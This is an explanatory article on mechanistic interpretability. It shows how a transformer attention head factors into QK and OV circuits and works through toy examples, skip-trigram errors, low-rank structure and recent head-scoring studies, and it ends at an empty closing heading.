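# QK and OV Circuits: How an Attention Head Factors into Where It Looks and What It Moves

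## What an attention head computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and many later language models keep only the half that generates text.

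An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one place in the text to another. Its weights form two separate matrices, called the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head takes information from, and the OV circuit determines what it takes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used this split to analyze small transformers. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm the network carries out.

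### From tokens to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Much of the research on attention heads uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GPT-2's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens and its maximum input as 1,024 tokens.

A matrix W_E, the embedding, holds one column of 768 numbers for every token on the list. In matrix terms a token is a vector t with 50,257 entries, all of them 0 except for a single 1, and W_E t is the column that the 1 selects. GPT-2 has another column for each of the 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's column, so the sum carries both what the token is and where it stands. (Many newer models leave position out of this sum and rotate the queries and keys instead.)

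That sum is the starting state of the residual stream. Each token position has one such vector, which every layer reads by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to by adding another vector. The vector has d_model entries, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small and up to tens of thousands in large models. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons do this.

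GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. But the MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so even a complete account of the heads would leave most of the model unexplained.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at a position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total to give probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John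 went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A gap of that size makes the right name e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the wrong one.

A transformer with no layers would compute W_U W_E t, which depends only on the current token. It could at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Although W_U is called the unembedding, it does not simply undo W_E, because a model that only returned the current token would predict badly. To use earlier tokens, the model needs attention.

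### One head, step by step

Suppose the model is working on the last "to" in the sentence about Mary and John. That position is the destination. "Mary", "John" and every other position up to and including the last "to" are its possible sources. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and it works internally with short vectors of length d_head, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. With x_i for the residual stream vector at destination i and x_j for the one at source j, the whole computation is:

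```
q_i = W_Q x_i      k_j = W_K x_j      v_j = W_V x_j

score_ij = (q_i · k_j) / sqrt(d_head)
A_ij     = exp(score_ij) / (sum of exp(score_im) over all m ≤ i)

r_i      = sum of A_ij v_j over all j ≤ i
output_i = W_O r_i
```

The head first computes a query, a key and a value at every position by multiplying the residual stream vector there by three different matrices. Every position needs all three because it is the destination for its own output and a source for later positions.

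The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key, divided by the square root of d_head. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which slows training. They noted that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. For d_head = 64, a typical dot product would then be around 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings it to around 1. The model also replaces the score of every source later than the destination with minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero. During training, a model without this mask could read the token it has to predict.

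Softmax turns the scores at one destination into the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to 1. Three sources with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the result vector r is (0.76, 0.33). Multiplying by W_O turns this short vector into one of length d_model, which the head adds to the residual stream at the destination. Wang and colleagues found that three heads in the late layers of GPT-2 Small attended from the final "to" to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59.

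Adding 10 to all three scores in the example leaves the attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores at the same destination. Elhage and colleagues count this among the difficulties of their approach, since they see no clearly right way to put the scores of different queries on one scale. The weights must also sum to 1, so a head always attends somewhere, even when no source fits its query. Heads often have a default position for these cases, such as the first token of the text, where the value vector tends to be small. A plot of raw attention weights can therefore show a large weight on a source from which the head moves almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at its source.

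### Many heads make one sum

Vaswani and colleagues describe the end of the computation differently. The layer joins the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Their model had 8 heads with result vectors of length 64, so the long vector had length 512, the same as d_model. In GPT-2 Small, 12 heads with result vectors of length 64 give a long vector of length 768, and the output matrix is 768 by 768.

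This looks as if the matrix mixes the heads together, but it doesn't. Cut the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one for each head. By the ordinary rule for multiplying a matrix by a vector, each block touches only its own head's numbers:

```
[W_O^1  W_O^2  ...  W_O^12] · (r^1, r^2, ..., r^12)
      = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + ... + W_O^12 r^12
```

For example, suppose two heads have the one-dimensional results 2 and 3, and the output matrix has columns (1, 4) and (0, 5). Multiplying the matrix by the concatenated results (2, 3) gives (2, 23). Multiplying each head's result by its own column and adding the products gives 2·(1, 4) + 3·(0, 5), which is also (2, 23).

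Each head has its own W_O and adds its own vector to the residual stream. All heads in a layer read the same input, so none depends on the others in that layer. The version that concatenates the heads' outputs into one long vector is popular because one big matrix multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) extend the sum to the logits in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Since W_U is linear as well, the logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. A head's term is only its direct effect, because its output can also affect the logits through later layers.

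### Shapes and conventions

From here on, vectors are columns and matrices multiply them from the left, as in Elhage and colleagues. Many papers and most code instead treat each token's vector as a row and put the matrix on its right, so each weight matrix there is the transpose of the one here.

| Matrix | Turns | Into | Shape (columns) | In GPT-2 Small | Shape (rows) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
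| W_E | token | residual stream vector | d_model × vocabulary | 768 × 50,257 | vocabulary × d_model |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | residual stream vector | query, key, value | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | d_model × d_head |
| W_O | result vector | head output | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | d_head × d_model |
| W_U | residual stream vector | logits | vocabulary × d_model | 50,257 × 768 | d_model × vocabulary |

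The attention pattern A has one row per destination and one column per source in both conventions.

The row convention also reverses the order of products. Elhage and colleagues write W_O W_V, while Ferrando and colleagues write W_V W_O, and the two products are transposes of each other. The query-key product is the same matrix in both conventions, written W_Q^T W_K with columns and W_Q W_K^T with rows.

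Some works mix the row and column conventions. Wang and colleagues give W_Q and W_K the row shape but W_V and W_O the column shape. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) stacks its tokens as rows but shapes its query, key and value weights for columns, so each formula needs a transpose. Anyone checking a claim in code will probably meet the row shapes. For example, TransformerLens, a library for inspecting models, lists W_E as vocabulary by d_model and W_K as d_model by d_head on its reference page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*.

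### Four ideas from linear algebra

One small matrix is enough to illustrate the terms that weight analyses rely on:

```
M = | 3  0 |
    | 4  5 |
```

A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns one number, x^T M y, that is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. For M = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], the number is 3·x1·y1 + 4·x2·y1 + 5·x2·y2. Each entry of M is the score for one pairing of a coordinate of x with a coordinate of y. For example, x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0) give 4, the entry in row 2, column 1.

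The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. M has rank 2. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) has rank 1, because it sends any input (a, b) to (a + b) times (1, 3). The output depends only on the sum a + b, so the difference a − b is lost.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. Their sum, 8, equals the sum of M's diagonal entries, and the same equality holds for every square matrix. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue comes out pointing the opposite way, and some matrices, such as rotations, have complex eigenvalues. Eigenvectors are defined only when inputs and outputs are in the same space, because the definition compares the two.

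The singular value decomposition (SVD) drops that requirement. It writes a matrix as a weighted sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which takes in one direction and puts out another. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. For M the pieces are:

```
| 3  0 |  =  | 1.5  1.5 |  +  |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |     | 4.5  4.5 |     | -0.5   0.5 |
```

The left piece responds to the direction (1, 1) and writes in the direction (1, 3), with a singular value of about 6.71. The right piece responds to (1, −1) and writes along (3, −1), with a singular value of about 2.24. Singular values are never negative, and here they differ from the eigenvalues, which are 5 and 3. The eigenvectors are also not at right angles. Transposing a matrix does not change its eigenvalues but exchanges the input and output directions of its SVD, so a reader who mistakes a row-convention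 matrix for a column-convention one will get the eigenvalues right but swap the input and output directions.

### Layer normalization

The formulas for a head omit layer normalization, which rescales a residual stream vector before a layer reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each block, but Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalize before each one. The heads then read a rescaled copy, and the stream itself stays unchanged. GPT-2 also normalizes once more just before W_U.

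This breaks linearity, since a vector and its double come out of the normalization identical. Most of the operation is harmless all the same. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix C, and the gains form a fixed diagonal matrix G. With σ(x) for the standard deviation and b for the constant, what a head reads through W_V is:

```
W_V · LN(x) = (W_V G C) x / σ(x) + W_V b
```

An analyst can therefore multiply G and C into W_V, W_Q and W_K once and use the products in their place. People call this folding in the layer norm. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, divide by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so C drops out.

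The division by σ(x) remains, because it changes with the input. Weight analyses usually treat it as a constant or ignore it, along with the added constants. For attention scores, this simplification matters more at the source than at the destination. Without the added constants, a score is a bilinear form in the two residual stream vectors, divided by σ at the destination and by σ at the source. The destination's σ is the same for every score in its row, so it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing the order of the sources. The source's σ varies between sources and can change their order.

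Elhage and colleagues accept the variable scale, but its main drawback is that they can't easily compare the sizes of contributions that pass through different layer norms. In the first attention layer, they avoid the problem by normalizing every column of W_E in advance. This is exact for their small models because those models keep positions out of the residual stream. In GPT-2, the first layer reads the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the scale depends on both. When Wang and colleagues measured how strongly heads in GPT-2 Small write towards a name, they tried to account for the last normalization, but left the scale out because the approximations were complicated and gave similar correlations.

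## Splitting a head into two matrices

A head's formulas contain four weight matrices and three short vectors for every position. Elhage and colleagues rewrote them with two matrices and no short vectors. Much of this algebra appears in earlier papers, and they see their contribution as using it to interpret trained models. The derivation here, like theirs, leaves out layer normalization and added constants.

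### Multiplying out queries, keys and values

Writing the dot product of a query and a key as a matrix product and regrouping gives:

```
q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j
```

The two weight matrices are now adjacent, so an analyst can multiply them once, without running the model. Their product, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, is the QK circuit. It is a d_model × d_model matrix, and the score is a bilinear form in the destination and source vectors.

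The output regroups in the same way. W_O is linear and the attention weights are plain numbers, so W_O can move inside the sum:

```
output_i = W_O (sum of A_ij W_V x_j) = sum of A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j
```

The product W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV circuit. It is also a d_model by d_model matrix, and it maps the vector at a source position to the vector the head would write if it put all its attention on that position.

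To treat all positions at once, let x hold one residual stream vector per position. Elhage and colleagues then write the whole head in two lines:

```
A    = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)
h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x
```

Softmax still applies to each destination separately, with later positions masked. The first line omits the division by the square root of d_head, which makes no difference because W_QK can absorb a constant factor.

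The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product. In A ⊗ W_OV, the matrix A mixes vectors across positions, and W_OV changes each vector on its own. With the vectors as the columns of x, the second line is the ordinary matrix product W_OV x A^T. The tensor form comes from the three steps of the usual computation: apply W_V at every position, mix the positions with A, and apply W_O at every position. As tensor products, with Id for the identity matrix, these steps are:

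```
(Id ⊗ W_O) · (A ⊗ Id) · (Id ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V
```

This follows from the identity (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS. The parts that act on positions multiply to A, and the parts that act on vectors multiply to W_O W_V. The order of mixing positions and transforming vectors therefore makes no difference.

An attention head is a very restricted kind of map. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the residual stream of GPT-2 Small holds 786,432 numbers at each layer. An unrestricted linear map from these numbers to the same number of outputs would need about 618 billion weights. A head uses a 1,024 by 1,024 attention pattern and a 768 by 768 matrix, which together have about 1.6 million entries.

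Neither line contains queries, keys or values, which are used only inside the head. Each query is compared only with keys from the same head, and each value is multiplied only by that head's W_O. The head affects the rest of the model only through its output, which depends on the four weight matrices only through W_QK and W_OV. The short vectors are only intermediate steps in computing that output, although their length limits the rank of both products.

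Computing queries and keys separately is still the sensible way to run a model. Elhage and colleagues call the two-matrix version horribly inefficient as an implementation. In GPT-2 Small, computing a score from a query and a key takes 64 multiplications per pair of positions, compared with 768 using W_QK.

The separate factors also matter for studying training, because training updates W_Q and W_K, not their product. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate which training texts cause a given head to form. They stack W_Q and W_K into one tall matrix instead of multiplying them, because their approximation assumes a layer that is linear in its weights, and the product would make the scores quadratic in the weights that training changes.

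### A head small enough to check by hand

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, and let each token's vector be one-hot, with a single 1 in the coordinate of its own number. Then d_model is 4. Let d_head be 2, ignore the score scaling, and use these weights:

```
W_Q = | 3 0 0 0 |   W_K = | 0 0 1 0 |   W_V = | 1 -1  0  0 |   W_O = W_V^T
      | 0 3 0 0 |         | 0 0 0 1 |         | 0  0  1 -1 |
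```

The two circuits are:

```
W_QK = | 0 0 3 0 |     W_OV = |  1 -1  0  0 |
       | 0 0 0 3 |            | -1  1  0  0 |
       | 0 0 0 0 |            |  0  0  1 -1 |
       | 0 0 0 0 |            |  0  0 -1  1 |
```

Rows of W_QK correspond to destination tokens and columns to source tokens. The score is 3 when the destination token is 0 and the source token is 2, or when the destination token is 1 and the source token is 3. All other pairs score 0. Each column of W_OV shows what the head writes when it attends to the corresponding source token. For token 2, it writes +1 in coordinate 2 and −1 in coordinate 3.

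In the sequence 2, 3, 0, the last position holds token 0, so its query is (3, 0). The keys of the three sources are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the scores are 3, 0 and 0. Row 0 of W_QK gives the same scores directly, in columns 2, 3 and 0. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045.

The values are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Their weighted average is about (0.045, 0.864), and multiplying it by W_O gives the output (0.045, −0.045, 0.864, −0.864). W_OV gives the same vector more directly, as 0.909 times its column 2 plus 0.045 times column 3 plus 0.045 times column 0.

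The middle position shows that attention weights alone don't determine what a head writes. Token 3 has a query of zero, so both sources it can see score 0 and get a weight of 0.5. But columns 2 and 3 of W_OV are exact opposites, so the two contributions cancel and the head writes nothing.

### Extending both matrices to the vocabulary

In the toy head every coordinate is a token, so anyone can read the matrices directly. The coordinates of a real residual stream don't correspond to tokens, so Elhage and colleagues follow each path through the model until it starts and ends at tokens. This gives matrices whose rows and columns are tokens again.

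They do this for a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. Its logits are a sum with one term for the token embeddings and one for each head:

```
logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + sum over heads h of (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

A^h    = softmax(t^T W_E^T W_QK^h W_E t)
```

Here t represents the whole text as a one-hot vector for each position. The W_U W_E term is the path that skips the heads, and a transformer with no layers would compute only this term. Each head's term is built from two matrices, each with a row and a column for every vocabulary token.

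The full QK circuit is W_E^T W_QK W_E. Its entry (b, a) is the part of the attention score from a destination with token b to a source with token a that depends on the tokens and not their positions. The full OV circuit is W_U W_OV W_E. Its entry (c, a) is the amount the head adds to the logit of token c when it puts all its attention on a source with token a. With an attention weight of 0.3, it adds 0.3 times that amount. The destination token doesn't appear in the full OV circuit, so two destinations that attend equally to the same source receive the same contribution from it.

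Reading a head then means looking up three tokens in two tables. One of the patterns that Elhage and colleagues found has "Israel" as the source, "K" as the destination and "nes" as the next token, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. The full QK circuit has a large entry for "K" attending to "Israel", and the full OV circuit has a large entry for "Israel" raising "nes". They call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can stand between the source and the other two. To find skip-trigrams, they pick a source token and list the largest entries in its column of each matrix. The QK column gives the likely destinations and the OV column gives the tokens whose logits rise. (The list of destinations is the less reliable of the two, since scores from different queries have no common scale.)

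With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a full OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries and would fill about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads has two matrices of this size. Nobody has to store them, because an analyst can compute a single column of the full OV matrix by multiplying one token's embedding by W_V, W_O and W_U in turn. In GPT-2 Small this takes about 39 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a moment.

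The size of these matrices is more of a problem for people than for computers. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database. They know what every query to it means, but it contains far too much to keep in mind. They also warn that a small entry doesn't show that a pattern is unimportant, because a head may have a weight of zero for a useful pattern that another head already covers.

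In a model with more layers, the vocabulary versions of W_QK and W_OV describe only part of what a head does, because they assume that the source and destination vectors are plain token embeddings. W_QK and W_OV themselves stay exact up to layer normalization, because they act on whatever the residual stream contains. A head in layer 8 reads vectors that seven earlier layers have added to, and its output can pass through later layers before it reaches W_U. The full OV circuit for such a head gives only the direct effect of the source's original embedding.

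### Holding the attention pattern fixed

The algebra separates the two matrices, but a head uses both at once, so it isn't obvious that we can study one without the other. Elhage and colleagues defend doing so with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a one-layer model on a text and save every head's attention pattern, which the QK circuits alone determine. If we then run the model again with the saved patterns in place of newly computed ones, the logits in this second run are a linear function of the tokens.

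The toy head shows what changes. On the sequence 2, 3, 0, the saved weights for the last position are 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. With these weights fixed, the output is:

```
0.909 W_OV x_1 + 0.045 W_OV x_2 + 0.045 W_OV x_3
```

With the attention weights frozen, doubling every input vector doubles the output. Without freezing, it also makes each score four times as large, because the score multiplies the destination vector and the source vector together. The score of 3 becomes 12, and the weight on the first position rises from 0.909 to above 0.9999. All of a head's nonlinearity is on the QK side, which computes the attention weights, and it comes from both this multiplication and the softmax.

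Freezing also lets an analyst separate how a change in the text affects what the head moves from how it affects where the head attends. Suppose the first token changes, making the sequence 3, 3, 0. With the saved weights, the head's output at the last position is about (0.045, −0.045, −0.955, 0.955). This differs from the original output only because the head now moves something else. With newly computed weights, no source matches the query of token 0 any more, so every source gets a third of the attention and the output is about (0.333, −0.333, −0.667, 0.667). The difference between these two outputs comes from the change in attention.

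The linear function holds only for the text that produced the attention patterns. A second-layer head computes its scores from a residual stream that the first layer has already written to, so its pattern depends on earlier heads' OV circuits as well as its own QK circuit. MLPs remain nonlinear even when the patterns are frozen.

Freezing attention patterns is also useful as an experimental control in deeper models. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues recorded all the patterns, then reran the model with those patterns forced while removing the heads' outputs from the residual stream and restoring saved ones in stages. Because the patterns were fixed, any change in the model's loss came from the information the heads moved, not from later heads attending to different places.

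### Errors that come from the factored form

Splitting the job between two matrices limits what a single head can express. Write a for the source token, b for the destination token and c for the next token. The boost that a head gives to c has roughly this form:

```
f(a, b, c) = f1(a, b) · f2(a, c)
```

The factor f1 is the attention weight from b to a, and f2 is the entry of the full OV circuit for a and c. This form is only approximate because the attention weight also depends on the other source tokens in the text. Neither factor contains both b and c, so for a given source token, the destination token cannot affect which next tokens the head promotes.

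Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". To help with both, a head must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and it must raise "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". It then also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Suppose the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and its OV entries for "keep" are 2 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The boosts are:

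| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "in" | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In this example the wrong phrase "in bay" gets the largest boost of the four. No choice of weights avoids the problem, because the two wanted boosts and the two unwanted boosts always have the same product. Both products contain the same four factors, and here both equal 1.2 (1.0 × 1.2 and 1.5 × 0.8). If a head gives both correct phrases a boost of 1, at least one of the wrong phrases also gets a boost of 1 or more.

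One head's boost doesn't determine the model's prediction by itself. A second head could handle "at bay" while the first handles "in mind". The direct path W_U W_E could also lower the logit for "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Both fixes use capacity that might be more useful elsewhere, and Elhage and colleagues think the model is probably better off overall tolerating the errors.

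They report seeing such errors often in the expanded weights of their one-layer models, though they chose the printed examples partly because they were interesting. They did not measure how much the errors increase prediction loss or whether they persist in larger models. The example does show that the weights can explain an otherwise baffling mistake. Someone who only saw the model favor "keep it in bay" would have no reason to connect this error with the two phrases the model gets right.

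### Scoring heads with and without the OV circuit

If the two halves are separate, measuring attention alone should miss part of what a head does. For example, a second head could have the same W_Q, W_K and W_V as the toy head but the opposite sign on W_O. On the sequence 2, 3, 0, both heads attend to token 2 with weight 0.909, but one raises coordinate 2 by 0.864 and the other lowers it by the same amount. No score computed only from attention weights distinguishes them.

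Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, prove the same thing for a family of published scores that add up weighted attention. The proof is short because these scores don't contain W_O. The paper also tests whether the omission matters in trained models, using heads that retrieve information from long texts.

Researchers have usually searched for such heads by their attention. Wu and colleagues (2025) credit a head when the position it attends to most lies inside the relevant passage and the token there is the one the model then generates. This works when the model copies the answer literally, but fails when it has to infer the answer from the passage, because a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the output towards the name "Yuki". When Gema and colleagues moved from a literal copying test to NoLiMa, a benchmark that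 requires such inference, the average score of the top head fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

Their own score, LOCOS, includes the OV circuit. For each source position, it takes the attention-weighted vector that the head writes from that position and computes its dot product with the correct answer token's row of W_U. It sums these dot products over the relevant passage and subtracts the average sum for a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. In the toy example, the first position would contribute +0.909 towards token 2 for the original head and −0.909 for its reversed twin.

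Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They then disabled the top heads and used ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the generated answers still matched the correct ones on 800 NoLiMa questions held out from the ranking. To disable a head, they replaced its query with a fixed average query, so that its attention no longer responded to the destination, and left W_V and W_O unchanged.

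In Qwen3-8B, the score without intervention was 0.401. Disabling the 50 heads that LOCOS ranked highest reduced it to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the token-matching score reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The gap between the two methods can't be attributed to the OV circuit alone, because LOCOS differs from the token-matching score both in including the OV output and in comparing the passage with the rest of the text.

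A control separates the two differences. Gema and colleagues kept the comparison between passage and text but used plain attention weights in place of the OV projection. The results below are answer scores after disabling the top heads, so a lower number means that the ranking found heads that matter more:

| Model | Heads disabled | Ranked by attention only | Ranked by LOCOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
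| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.148 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.346 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.118 | 0.369 |

LOCOS was also better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two rankings did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The OV circuit therefore helped in three models, made little difference in two and hurt in one. The reversal in Gemma-3-27B has no clear explanation. LOCOS ignores what later layers do to a head's output. A version with a learned correction for this closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but did worse than plain LOCOS when only a few were. Attention, measured properly, is evidently a much better guide than the comparison with the older score suggests.

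Gema and colleagues also disabled the heads at the bottom of the LOCOS ranking, which push towards the answer mainly from outside the relevant passage. The answer scores stayed near their starting level, so pushing towards the answer is not enough to make a head important for this task. This control addresses the concern that the test is circular because LOCOS selects heads that push towards the right answer, and disabling them must lower that answer's logit.

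Chen and colleagues have a different kind of evidence, from how induction heads form during training in small Pythia models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "A B ... A" it raises the logit of B. Their method uses a probe, a number that measures how well a head does its job, and estimates how much each training text would shift that number if it were weighted slightly more in training.

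Their main probe covers the full head. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they scored the influence of 1,024,000 training samples from the period in which the induction head forms, then added copies of the 100,000 most influential samples to training at step 900. This made the induction head form sooner than adding random samples did.

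They then replaced the probe with one that measures only whether the head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence. The training samples selected with this QK-only probe had a weaker effect than those selected with the full-head probe. Chen and colleagues show the gap only as training curves, so its size is hard to judge. Samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, but chosen without the influence scores, also did worse than the full-head selection, so repetition alone doesn't explain the advantage.

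The QK-only probe measures only a head's attention pattern, which doesn't depend on the head's own W_V or W_O, so the probe's gradient with respect to both matrices is zero. It therefore misses any improvement that training text makes to what the head copies. The QK and OV circuits also affect each other during training, though not in a finished model. Training strengthens attention to a source only if the head writes something useful from it, so improving the OV circuit also helps the QK circuit improve.

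## What low rank means for a head

In GPT-2 Small, W_QK and W_OV are both 768 by 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64. Everything the head moves has to pass through the 64 numbers between W_V and W_O.

### Why the rank is at most d_head

W_OV first maps its input to a vector of length 64, then multiplies that vector by W_O. The output is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of W_O, so W_OV has rank at most 64. The same argument applies to W_QK, because W_Q^T also has 64 columns. Multiplying by further matrices can't raise the rank, so the full QK and OV circuits have rank at most 64 too, even though they have 50,257 rows and columns.

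GPT-2 Small reaches the bound. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that all of the model's head weight matrices have a numerical rank of exactly 64. When W_V and W_O both have rank 64, so does their product, because W_V can produce every 64-dimensional vector and W_O maps no two of them to the same output.

*SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bound also holds in models that rotate queries and keys by position. The rotation R acts on the d_head-dimensional queries and keys, so the score matrix for a given distance is W_Q^T R W_K. This matrix still has rank at most d_head, and it reads the same input directions at every distance.

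### What a head reads and writes

In GPT-2 Small, each head's W_V reads from a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. It maps any part of a vector orthogonal to that subspace to zero, so the other 704 dimensions have no effect on what the head moves. Each head has three such read subspaces, one each for W_Q, W_K and W_V, and a 64-dimensional subspace that W_O writes to.

The toy head with four tokens shows how differently W_Q, W_K and W_V can read the same vector. Its W_V reads the difference between coordinates 0 and 1 and the difference between coordinates 2 and 3. Both differences are zero for the vector (5, 5, 0, 0), so its value is (0, 0). Its key is also (0, 0), but its query is (15, 15) because W_Q reads coordinates 0 and 1 separately. Information can therefore affect where a head attends even if the head can't move it.

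Small subspaces let different parts of a model use the residual stream without interfering. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap, because d_head is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model. They also found that in models with a large d_model, the token embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free for other uses.

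The residual stream doesn't have enough room for every head to have its own separate subspace. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have 9,216 write dimensions between them, 12 times as many as the residual stream has. A small subspace also doesn't isolate a head automatically. On average, a random vector has 1/12 of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace, which is about 29% of its length. So if a head can't read some piece of information, that is probably a result of training.

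A head's 64 dimensions can be too few for some jobs and too many for others. A head can move information between positions only through its value vector, and Elhage and colleagues say that models sometimes use a second head with the same attention pattern to get more capacity. They also call heads unwieldy for small jobs, such as passing on whether a text is past or present tense, because each head has a single attention pattern and far more dimensions than such a job needs.

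### Computing with the factors

The narrow middle also makes very large matrices manageable. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping a product in factored form, split at its narrowest point. For the full OV circuit this gives:

```
W_U W_OV W_E = A B

A = W_U W_O    (50,257 × 64)
B = W_V W_E    (64 × 50,257)
```

The two factors hold about 6.4 million numbers and take up 26 megabytes, compared with about 10 gigabytes for the product.

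Eigenvalues are easy to get from this form, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose ABv = λv for some nonzero λ and v. Multiplying both sides by B gives (BA)(Bv) = λ(Bv). The vector Bv can't be zero, since ABv would then be zero, so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA. The same argument works in the other direction.

BA is only 64 by 64, and the other 50,193 eigenvalues of AB are zero. The work of finding eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's size, so finding them for BA takes about 480 million times less work than for AB. In the toy head, W_V W_O is a 2 by 2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 2, and those of the 4 by 4 matrix W_OV are 2, 2, 0 and 0.

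Swapping the order of the factors can change the product's singular values and its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. The toy head's W_QK has two entries of 3 and is zero elsewhere, so its singular values are 3, 3, 0 and 0 and its Frobenius norm is √18, or about 4.24. The swapped product, W_K W_Q^T, is the 2 by 2 zero matrix, with norm 0, because W_Q reads only coordinates 0 and 1 and W_K reads only coordinates 2 and 3. The eigenvalues still agree, since all of them are zero for both products.

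There are correct shortcuts for both quantities:

```
||AB||_F^2 = Tr( (A^T A)(B B^T) )

A = Q1 R1,  B^T = Q2 R2   →   AB = Q1 (R1 R2^T) Q2^T
```

The first line needs only two 64 by 64 matrices. For the toy W_QK, these are W_Q W_Q^T, with 9s on its diagonal, and W_K W_K^T, which is the identity. The trace of their product is 18, as it should be. The second line uses a QR factorization to write each factor as the product of a matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a 64 by 64 matrix, R1 or R2. Multiplying by the first matrix doesn't change lengths, so AB has the same singular values as R1 R2^T.

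### The Frobenius-norm error of 2021

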